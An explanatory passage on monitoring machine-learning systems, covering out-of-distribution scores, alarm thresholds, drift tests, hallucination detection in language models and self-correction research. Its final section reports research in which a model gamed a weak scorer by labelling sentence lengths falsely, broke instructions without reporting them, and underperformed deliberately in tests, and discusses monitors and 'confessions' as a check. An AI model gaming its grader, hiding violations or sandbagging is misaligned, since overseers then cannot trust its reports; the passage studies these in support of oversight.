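If each machine had kept its last good file, it would have rejected the new one, carried on with the old list of about 60 features and alerted an engineer. Visitors would probably have noticed nothing. The engineers' repair did much the same thing, three hours into the outage. Each machine would have needed a stored copy of the old file in case it restarted, and an alarm for when that copy became too old, because Cloudflare updates the file often to keep up with bots' changing tactics.

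This response also needs a check that rejects the bad file. If each of the 60 features had appeared exactly twice, the file would have had 120 rows and stayed under the limit of 200. A rule against duplicates would have caught the error, as would a volume rule that compared each file's row count with that of the previous file.

Cloudflare has since changed its systems to keep the old configuration when they can't read a new one. If no old configuration is available, the bot-detection system lets traffic through. Most configuration changes now reach a small share of traffic first, and Cloudflare's systems reverse them automatically if health measurements get worse. A gradual release can catch a bad file that passes every rule if the measurements include bot scores as well as crashes and error pages.

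## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and setting the alarm threshold

Drift tests can show that a whole batch of data has changed, but a driverless car or a system that reads mammograms has to judge each image as it arrives. A monitor can do this by scoring how unusual each input is and raising an alarm if the score passes a threshold. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data out-of-distribution.

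Most of these scores use numbers that the network already computes, so engineers can add a monitor to a trained network without retraining it. The second-to-last layer produces a list of numbers called features, which summarise the input. The last layer turns the features into one raw number per class, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Four ways to score an input

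The simplest score is the network's probability for the class it chooses. If the logits are *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>K</sub>, this maximum softmax probability is

max<sub>k</sub> exp(*z*<sub>k</sub>) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>).

A low probability for a network's chosen class suggests a problem. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested networks for images, text and speech. This probability was usually lower for unfamiliar inputs, and for inputs the network got wrong, than for inputs it got right. But it is a poor estimate of the chance that the network is right. When they fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91 per cent.

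The energy score, from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, also uses only the logits:

*E* = −log Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z*<sub>j</sub>).

Training tends to lower the energy of familiar inputs, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar one.

Suppose a car's classifier chooses between "clear road", "vehicle" and "pedestrian", and its training images included no overturned lorries.

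| Image | Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 10, 5, 4 | 0.991 | −10.01 |
| Overturned lorry | 5, 0, −1 | 0.991 | −5.01 |

For the clear road, the maximum probability is 1 / (1 + e<sup>−5</sup> + e<sup>−6</sup>) = 1 / 1.0092 = 0.991, and the energy is −(10 + log 1.0092) = −10.01. The lorry's logits are all 5 lower. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the network labels the lorry "clear road" with the same 99.1 per cent probability. The lorry's energy is 5 higher, at −5.01, so a threshold of −7 would separate the two images.

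Liu and colleagues give a real pair of this kind, from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The maximum probability was 1.0 for a familiar photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They also tested both scores on six sets of unfamiliar images, with each threshold set to accept 95 per cent of familiar ones. On average, the monitor missed 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images when it used the maximum probability and 33 per cent when it used the energy score.

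The other two scores measure distances between features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

*d*²(*x*) = min<sub>c</sub> (*f*(*x*) − *μ*<sub>c</sub>)ᵀ *S*<sup>−1</sup> (*f*(*x*) − *μ*<sub>c</sub>).

Here *f*(*x*) is the input's list of features, *μ*<sub>c</sub> is the average list for training images of class *c*, and the covariance matrix *S* describes how features vary within a class. The formula measures distance relative to this variation. Suppose two features vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input that differs from the class average by 4 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (4/2)² = 4, which is not very unusual. The same difference in only the second feature gives (4/0.5)² = 64.

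The Mahalanobis score assumes that the features of each class form a single bell-shaped cloud. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, found that real features failed a statistical test of this assumption. Their score scales each list of features to length 1, giving *z*, and measures the distance to the *k*-th closest training image, *z*<sub>(k)</sub>:

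*r*<sub>k</sub> = ‖*z* − *z*<sub>(k)</sub>‖.

The experiments used *k* = 50 for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, so a few odd training images near the input make little difference to the score. With thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images, the score missed 29 per cent of unfamiliar ones and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38 per cent.

The two logit scores need almost no extra computation. The nearest-neighbour score requires storing features for the training images and searching them for every input. Sun and colleagues report that modern search software takes milliseconds even for billions of images, but a later benchmark study listed this score among those that can greatly increase running time. An engineer with 7.5 milliseconds per image for all fault protection would have to time the search on the car's computer.

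### Inputs far from the training data and close to it

The benchmark study, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), compares about 40 methods. For a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the "far" test images include textures and wildlife species. The "near" images mostly show objects that resemble ImageNet's classes but belong to none of them. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen unfamiliar image as more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent.

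In *Don't Replace, Complement*, Shin and Kim (2026) ran the same benchmark on more networks. The table combines Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, an older design, with Shin and Kim's results for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer.

| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 86.0 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 62.4 | 79.0 |
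| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4 | 74.3 | 79.0 | 92.7 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 71.1 | 90.2 | 73.9 | 90.7 |

All four scores did worse on near images, partly because Zhang and colleagues sorted ImageNet's test sets into near and far by how difficult they were for detectors. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, they sorted the images by content, and the maximum probability did slightly better on near images (80.3) than on far ones (77.8).

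The best score also depends on the network. The Mahalanobis distance came last on ResNet-50 and first on ViT-B/16. Much of its weakness on ResNet-50 comes from differences in the length of the feature vectors. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) scales the vectors to length 1 before computing the distance. In Shin and Kim's tests, this raised the near result on ResNet-50 from 55.4 to 74.7 and the far result to 95.1. A team should compare scores on its own network before choosing one.

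Shin and Kim explain why near images are harder to detect. Members of each class typically activate certain features. A far image mostly fails to activate the features typical of the class the network picks, while a near image activates them much as a real member would. Shin and Kim's method finds 16 feature directions that are especially active for each class, measures how unusual the input is along them, and adds the result to an existing score. This improved near detection in all 126 combinations of 18 scores and seven networks, but the gains were modest. For example, detection performance using the Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B/16 rose from 79.0 to 80.9.

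Other recent methods show a similar gap. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text, and reports 84.2 on one of the near sets and 96.7 on textures. *DUO* (2026), which uses an image-generating model, reports an average of 83.5 on near images for the two CIFAR sets, against 79.4 for the next best method. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) notes that some detectors still do poorly even on extremely strange inputs.

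A low score on a near test can also come from a mistake in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a detector for documents with an AUROC of 32.6, far worse than guessing. The testers had labelled one class as unfamiliar although the model had trained on it and the detector's reference data contained it. Retraining the model without that class raised the AUROC to 91.1. The paper's audit of 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets found no sign that the usual way of building them causes this error.

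### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) objects to the whole approach. A feature distance measures whether an input's features are unusual, and a logit score measures whether the network is unsure which known class to choose, but neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

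In one experiment, a network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy and was then shown pictures of dogs. Its features for cats and dogs overlapped almost completely, because telling cats from trucks doesn't require features that separate cats from dogs. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 53.7, where 50 is chance. Moving the threshold can't help much here, because the network barely computes the information that the monitor needs.

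To find how well any feature score could separate familiar from unfamiliar images, Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features from both kinds, which a real monitor would not have. On a hard test where the unfamiliar images closely resembled the familiar ones, the classifier's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect, even with features from the largest network, which had trained on internet-scale data.

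Logit scores also cause false alarms on ordinary inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct and the network divides its probability between them. When Li and colleagues used these scores to tell such photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was only about 60.

A detector that recognised every unfamiliar input would still raise false alarms and miss errors. If a hospital buys a new scanner, the monitor may flag its images as unusual even though the network classifies them correctly. The network may also miss a faint tumour on an ordinary scan. ResNet-50 misclassifies about 24 per cent of ordinary ImageNet test images, and a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would flag none of these errors.

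Zhang and colleagues measured part of this problem by adding corrupted images, drawings and other altered pictures of known classes to the familiar group. The near AUROC fell by more than 10 points for most detectors, because they tended to flag the altered pictures. Some of those alarms would have been useful, since the network's accuracy fell from 76 per cent on the original images to 54 per cent on the mixture.

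Training a network to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs can reduce its accuracy on the classes it knows. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, using a set of unrelated pictures. Detection improved on most tests, but accuracy on altered pictures of the known classes dropped by more than 10 per cent. They recommend deciding first whether the system should cope with a given change or flag it.

Supporters of these monitors reply that if an input belongs to none of the known classes, such as an overturned lorry shown to the car's three-class network, every answer the network can give is wrong. The benchmarks mostly test this case. Supporters add that an alarm can be useful even when the answer is right. For example, a hospital's evidence of accuracy comes from scans like those in its tests, so it doesn't cover a scan from a new machine.

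Shin and Kim chose features using only familiar data and improved every score they tested, which counters Li and colleagues' argument that a monitor can't pick out the most useful features without examples of the unfamiliar inputs. But errors on near images remained large, and no choice of features would have helped much with the dogs.

Another option is to train a detector on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that such detectors tend to do better, but need complete and accurate labels. They may also fail on kinds of input they weren't trained on. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as an "other" class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the "other" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

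### Predicting errors directly

Failure prediction aims to flag inputs that the network will get wrong, whether or not they are unfamiliar. Testers judge it by comparing scores for correct and incorrect answers. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated it as a separate task from detecting unfamiliar inputs, and found that the maximum softmax probability separated correct answers from incorrect ones with an AUROC of 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100.

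The main weakness of the maximum probability as a warning sign is that a classifier can be confidently wrong. On CIFAR-10, the average probability for a wrong answer was still 80 per cent. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, point out that the probability barely changes when the features change but the logits stay almost the same. Their method also checks how typical the features that barely affect the logits are for the predicted class. It matched or outperformed the maximum probability in 382 of 385 tests on altered or unusual images.

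For most systems, predicting failures is a better target than detecting unusual inputs, because wrong answers are what harm users. But a failure predictor needs labelled test cases that resemble the inputs the system will meet in use, and unexpected situations have no labelled cases. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) therefore recommends testing a classifier and its monitor together on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The test should count confident errors on both kinds of input.

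### Setting a threshold

Engineers can set a threshold using ordinary data alone. They score ordinary inputs that the network did not train on, sort the scores, and choose the value that gives a false alarm rate they can accept. With 10,000 ordinary scans and a target of 1 per cent, the threshold is the 9,900th smallest score, so 100 scans lie above it. Engineers then score known faulty or unfamiliar cases to estimate how many the monitor would catch.

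Many studies use a threshold that accepts 95 per cent of familiar inputs, which is convenient for comparing methods but unsuitable for many products. At that threshold, a car that processes ten images a second would raise a false alarm about every two seconds.

Published "FPR95" figures also need care, because the term has two meanings. Liu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues use it for a miss rate, the share of unfamiliar inputs missed when the monitor accepts 95 per cent of familiar ones. Zhang and colleagues use it for a false alarm rate, the share of familiar inputs flagged when the monitor catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar ones.

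### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are faulty. Its monitor catches 95 per cent of the faulty requests and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others. Each day it raises 95 true alarms and 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 false ones, so only 0.94 per cent of its 10,094 alarms are real. Staff who investigate them may stop looking carefully because they so rarely find a fault.

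AUROC does not show this, because it doesn't depend on how common faults are. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also report a measure based on precision, the share of alarms that are real. Their digit recogniser made errors on 1.7 per cent of images. The AUROC for detecting these errors was 97, but the average precision over all thresholds was about 48 per cent.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose it has the same catch rate and false alarm rate as the first, is independent of it, and runs only on requests the first flagged.

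| | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| Both checks, independent | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Both checks, second wrongly confirms 30% of the first's false alarms | 90 | 3,000 | 3% |

The second check discards about five true alarms a day, but it reduces the number staff have to investigate from 10,094 to 190. It runs on only about 1 per cent of requests, so it can be slow or use a lot of computation. To get the same result from the first check alone, engineers would have to reduce its false alarm rate to about 0.01 per cent without making it miss more faults.

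The last row shows how much the benefit of a second check depends on its errors being independent of the first's. Two scores computed from the same network's features are likely to be wrong about the same inputs, so a second check helps more if it uses other information, such as radar.

### Trading answers for accuracy

A system can reduce its errors by abstaining when a score is poor, either by declining to answer or by passing the case to a person. A stricter threshold usually lowers the error rate among the cases the system answers, but the system answers fewer cases. Researchers call this error rate "risk" and the share of cases answered "coverage", which is different from fault coverage.

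Suppose a network reads 1,000 mammograms and gets 50 wrong. The hospital sends the 200 with the lowest scores to a doctor, and these include 30 of the errors. The network now makes 20 errors in 800 scans, so its error rate falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent. If the hospital had chosen the 200 at random, the rate would have stayed at about 5 per cent. The improvement depends on how well the scores separate wrong readings from correct ones, and it requires a doctor to read 200 scans.

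Setting aside the predictions that a monitor flags can reduce the average error by only a small amount. *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) describes a model that simulates fluids in magnetic fields and can run both forwards and backwards. A monitor uses the mismatch after a round trip to predict the model's error. Setting aside the 10, 20 and 30 per cent of predictions with the highest predicted error reduced the average error by 7, 15 and 23 per cent. Setting aside the latest steps of each simulation instead, without a monitor, reduced it by 2, 5 and 9 per cent.

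Abstention can also fail when conditions change. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models that classify satellite images. Low confidence was a useful sign of error on clean images, but on altered images the models were confident in many of their wrong answers. Sending low-confidence cases to a person did not remove those errors. A hospital that plots error rate against the share of cases answered should therefore include scans from other machines and patient groups.

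### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that gives a 1 per cent error rate on test data may do worse on new cases, partly because the team picked it to suit that data. Conformal risk control corrects for this. It needs *n* labelled cases that were not used in training, and a loss for each case that lies between 0 and a maximum *B*. It also needs a setting λ, such as the strictness of the monitor, and the loss must never rise as λ increases. If R̂(λ) is the average loss on the *n* cases, the method picks the smallest λ for which

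*n*/(*n* + 1) × R̂(λ) + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α.

For the mammogram network, the loss is 1 if the network answers without a doctor and is wrong, and 0 otherwise. With 999 labelled scans and a target of 1 per cent, the condition becomes (errors + 1) / 1,000 ≤ 0.01. The hospital therefore chooses the least strict setting that leaves at most nine unflagged errors among the 999 scans.

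This limits wrong answers as a share of all scans, including those that go to a doctor. If the network answers half the scans, a 1 per cent limit allows 2 per cent of its answers to be wrong.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) stresses that the guarantee is an average over both the labelled cases and the new one. A hospital that draws an unusually easy set of 999 scans can end up with an error rate above 1 per cent. The guarantee also does not hold separately for each group of patients.

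The loss must also never rise as the monitor gets stricter. A loss that counts both missed cancers and unnecessary referrals can violate this condition. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that the expected loss can be almost as high as the maximum when the condition fails. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces each case's loss at a given setting with its highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can make the threshold much too cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead bases a guarantee on how stable the chosen setting is when the data change slightly.

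The most important condition is that the old and new cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. This holds if all the scans are random draws from the same population, but fails if the hospital changes its scanner, its patients change or a software update alters the images. With the standard method, the guarantee can therefore fail in the situations that a monitor for unfamiliar inputs is meant to catch. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) develops a version of the method for data that may not be exchangeable.

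### Detecting slow change

A gradual change may never push a single day's figures past an alarm limit. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test adds up small deviations until together they are conclusive. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), Page introduced the CUSUM chart in 1954.

Suppose a screening service reads 2,500 mammograms a day and its monitor normally flags 25, give or take 5. A daily alarm limit of 40 would rarely cause a false alarm. After a supplier changes some scanner parts, the average rises to 30. The daily count then exceeds 40 on only about one day in 30, so the change could go unnoticed for a month.

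A CUSUM test keeps a running total *S*. If the monitor flags *x*<sub>t</sub> scans on day *t*, the new total is

*S*<sub>t</sub> = max(0, *S*<sub>t−1</sub> + *x*<sub>t</sub> − 27.5).

The figure of 27.5 is halfway between the normal average and the higher average the service wants to detect. On normal days the total tends to fall back to zero. After the change it grows by an average of 2.5 a day, so it takes about ten days to reach an alarm limit of 25. A lower limit would detect the change sooner but cause more false alarms.

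The same test can track the network's errors, but *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) calls this impractical when labels arrive late, as biopsy results may. Teams then have to track the inputs or the predictions, assuming that a change in either may mean worse performance. For example, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a study of models that detect COVID-19. The study applied CUSUM to a measure of how much recent audio recordings differed from earlier ones.

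In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) track how much several predictive models disagree, so that their monitor avoids alarms about harmless changes. The monitor had a low false alarm rate when a shift did not make the model worse. They also tested it on a large set of hospital records.

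## Checking a language model's answers

A network that classifies scans picks one of a few classes, so a monitor can score how clearly that class outscored the others. A language model writes free text. The same correct answer can be worded in many ways, and a wrong answer usually reads as smoothly as a right one. A language model can also decline to answer, so OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* argues that false statements are not inevitable, though many current models guess instead of declining.

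### How often models guess, and why

Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" covers only the questions that a model failed to answer correctly. It is the share of those on which the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The table's spring figures come from The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently*, and the September figures come from Artificial Analysis itself.

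| Model | Reported in 2026 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | Spring | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Spring | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | Spring | 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | September | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), maximum effort | September | 51% |

The rate is the share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly on which it guessed wrongly instead of declining. It is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong. GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, guessed wrongly on 37 per cent and declined 6 per cent. Its rate is therefore 86 per cent (37 out of 43), but about 39 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong (37 out of 94). A low rate doesn't show that a model is useful, either. A model that declined every question would score zero, and Artificial Analysis lists the lowest rate, 1 per cent,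 for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B.

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) trace guessing to both stages of training. In the first stage, a model learns the statistics of a huge body of text. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model can only memorise them. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the researchers predict that the model will give a false answer for at least 20 per cent of birthdays, even if the text contains no mistakes.

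Later training could teach the model to decline to answer, but developers want high benchmark scores, and nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined give no credit for "I don't know". On those nine, a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while declining scores 0, so guessing always has the higher expected score. The version of the paper in *Nature* is titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

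Kalai and colleagues propose a rule that each question would state openly. The model should answer only if its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. A correct answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* = 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points. Answering with an 80 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, so the model should decline. With a 95 per cent chance the expected score is 0.5. The rule removes the reward for guessing, but a model can follow it only if it has a good estimate of *p*.

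### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The estimate that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model already assigned to each token as it wrote the answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer. For example, five tokens at 0.9 each give 0.59. Long answers get low products because they have more tokens, so engineers often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

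A related measure, token entropy, is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) treats high token entropy as a warning of a possible false statement. But the model may be unsure only about the wording, such as whether to start with "Paris" or "The capital" when both lead to the same answer. If a company does not release these probabilities, a customer can run the text through an open model, but this measures the open model's uncertainty.

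Developers can also ask the model how confident it is, which takes a few more tokens. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on guessing authors' ages, and DeepSeek V4 stated the highest confidence but had the lowest accuracy. After seeing the correct answers, it also gave the most self-critical explanations of the six. It used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of 114 sessions, mostly about its own reasoning in the passages the researchers read. The task is narrow, but the results show that neither high stated confidence nor a thoughtful account of a mistake is good evidence of sound judgement.

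Training can make stated confidence more useful. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) describes models that learned to state their confidence. When the stated confidence was low, the models wrote longer answers with more checking, even though their training had not included examples of checking.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether the model's answer is wrong. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results, which takes almost no time. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) describes a comparison for one model on one set of questions. The probe scored 0.85 on a standard measure of how well a method separates right answers from wrong ones, while asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. The activations therefore contained information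 about errors that the model's verdict did not reflect.

A probe requires access to the model's activations, which customers of a commercial service normally lack. Like other failure predictors, it also requires labelled answers and may not work on unfamiliar questions.

### Repeated sampling and semantic entropy

Language models usually choose tokens partly at random, so asking the same question again can produce a different answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July (or 7 March, if it put the month first), 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, and the disagreement alone would have been enough to flag an error.

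Comparing free text is harder, because two answers can differ in wording and agree in meaning. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the answers first. As *HalluScan* (2026) sets out the method, a second, smaller model takes two answers and judges whether each implies the other. If both do, the answers go in the same group. If *p*<sub>k</sub> is the share of answers in group *k*, the semantic entropy is

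*H* = −Σ<sub>k</sub> *p*<sub>k</sub> log *p*<sub>k</sub>.

Suppose a model answers a question about the year of a drug's approval ten times. Six answers mean 2011, three mean 2013 and one means 2009. Then

*H* = −(0.6 log 0.6 + 0.3 log 0.3 + 0.1 log 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

The entropy would have been 0 if all ten answers had meant 2011, and log 10, or 2.30, if each had given a different year. Dividing the example's entropy by this maximum gives 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all ten answers had meant 2011 but each had been worded differently, an entropy based on exact wording would have been 2.30. Engineers choose the alarm threshold as they would for any other monitor.

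Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues tested the method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models Using Semantic Entropy* (2024). Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy over exact wordings scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The models are now old, but later work still uses the method as a baseline.

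The main drawback of semantic entropy is the amount of computation it needs. Ten samples take about ten times the computation of one answer, and comparing every pair in both directions takes 90 further judgements by the smaller model. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces this with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) avoids repeated sampling in use by training a linear probe to predict the semantic entropy from the activations of a single pass. According to *SEReDeEP* (2025), the probe loses only about 10 per cent of precision. But because it is trained to predict whether the model's answers would disagree, it misses the same kinds of errors as semantic entropy.

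Other successors to semantic entropy try to improve the signal. Sorting answers into groups treats any two answers in different groups alike, whether they nearly match or contradict each other. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes several methods that use degrees of similarity instead. It also proposes three new methods that combine semantic entropy with the token probabilities of the answers already sampled. One of these uses the number of groups to decide which signal to rely on, which makes sense because semantic entropy is always 0 when there is only one group, while the token probabilities may still indicate uncertainty.

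For long answers, checking individual claims is more useful than scoring the whole answer once. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a check that draws 25 new answers to the prompt and records whether each supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim's score is the entropy over those three outcomes. This score needs to be read alongside the most common outcome, because 25 contradictions give the same entropy of 0 as 25 confirmations.

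### Errors that repetition can't reveal

Repeated sampling detects answers that vary. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the entropy across the samples is 0, just as it is for a consistently correct answer. *From Tokens to Semantics* states that consistently confident errors remain difficult to identify even when token probabilities are added.

For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". Every answer was 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. If eight of the answers were 2 and two were 3, the semantic entropy would be 0.50. That is lower than the entropy for the drug's approval date, where the most common answer might well be right. A threshold of 0.7 would flag the date but not the letter count, and a majority vote on the letter count would choose 2.

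Errors of this kind can come from a false statement that appears often in the training text, or from a way of processing text that makes a task hard. For example, counting letters in "DEEPSEEK" is hard for a model that receives the word as a few tokens instead of separate letters. In an agent, a tool that returns an out-of-date price will lead all ten samples to repeat it. To catch such errors, a check needs something the repeated answers do not share, such as a different procedure, a different model or a fact from an outside source. A different procedure worked for the letter count when DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), spelled the word letter by letter and got 1.

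### Can a model correct its own answer?

A model can also review its own work. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tests a procedure in which the model writes an answer, critiques it, and uses the critique to write a new answer. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction if the model receives no outside information at any step.

Huang, Chen and colleagues pointed out in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) that some promising early results came from experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to school mathematics problems without that help, its accuracy fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round and 89.0 after two.

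A model that reviews its own answers can spoil more than it corrects. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right, then flags half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. Of the answers it flags, it corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and spoils half of the right ones. It therefore corrects 40 answers (200 × 0.5 × 0.4) and spoils 40 (800 × 0.1 × 0.5), for no net gain. If the same model had started with 950 right answers, it would have corrected 10 and spoiled about 48. A more accurate model has more right answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to correct, so it needs a reviewer with fewer false alarms.

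*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025) proves, for a simplified model of step-by-step reasoning, that checking one's own steps improves accuracy even when the checker is weak, as long as both kinds of checking error stay within certain bounds.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, asked whether models fail to correct errors because they can't recognise them. Tsui placed the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and kept everything else the same. The "blind spot" is the proportional fall in the rate of correct answers when the mistake is in the model's reply instead of the user's message. If the model answers correctly in 80 per cent of cases with the mistake in the user's message and 28 per cent with it in its own reply, the blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65 per cent.

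The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the average by 89.3 per cent, so the models could correct many of these errors but usually didn't. Tsui traces this to training data. In five ordinary training sets, the typical example contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while these words were common in text written by reasoning models. Training on 5,306 examples of corrections reduced the blind spot by 76 per cent.

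Most of these errors were transplanted. When Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them to the models as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent. The headline figure therefore greatly overstates how much prompting a model to stop and look again helps with its real mistakes.

Reasoning models often write "wait", but they don't necessarily find many errors when they do. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports that most of their rechecks only confirm the earlier result. This is weak evidence that the rechecks are useless, since a useful check would also confirm most results if most steps were right. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) provides stronger evidence because it includes wrong answers. It found that the checks DeepSeek-R1 makes after producing an answer corrected only five failed answers, all by fixing the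 formatting. DeepSeek-R1 is no longer a leading model, and the result does not cover errors that a model catches before it settles on an answer. For now, an engineer should treat a model's final check of its own work as weak, unless tests on the product's own questions show otherwise.

### Training models to report their own failures

A model that can't repair an answer may still be able to report that something is wrong with it. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to follow its main answer with a "confession". In the confession, the model lists the instructions its answer should have satisfied, judges whether it satisfied each one, and notes any doubts. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score never affects the reward for the main answer, so the model doesn't lose any of that reward by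 reporting a shortcut.

In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. OpenAI words this as a share of all cases, including those in which the model obeyed. If the model had misbehaved in a fifth of all cases, for example, it would have failed to report 22 per cent of its misbehaviour.

In one experiment, a model was trained to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The scoring model was bad at counting, and the model in training learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence regardless of its length. The scores for the letters became less accurate as training went on. The same scorer also judged the trained model's confessions of its failures, but these improved, and by the end the model reported nearly all of them.

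Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why training can favor honest confessions. If a false confession would fool the scorer half the time, an honest one still earns more reward as long as the scorer accepts it more than half the time. An honest confession is easy to accept because it points to the evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* objects that this works only when the model admits to doing something wrong, because checking a report that all is well is as hard as checking the original answer. The commenter expects the method to help with today's models but not with much stronger ones.

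Barak and colleagues also compared confessions before and after training. Training made the model clearly more likely to report bad behaviour, but made little difference when the model had behaved well. Results got worse on a test of deliberate underperformance. In most of the failures on that test, the model reported that it had submitted wrong answers but not that it had done so to avoid a stated consequence of scoring well. A monitor was often less effective when given the confession instead of the model's written reasoning, though confessions helped in some tests.

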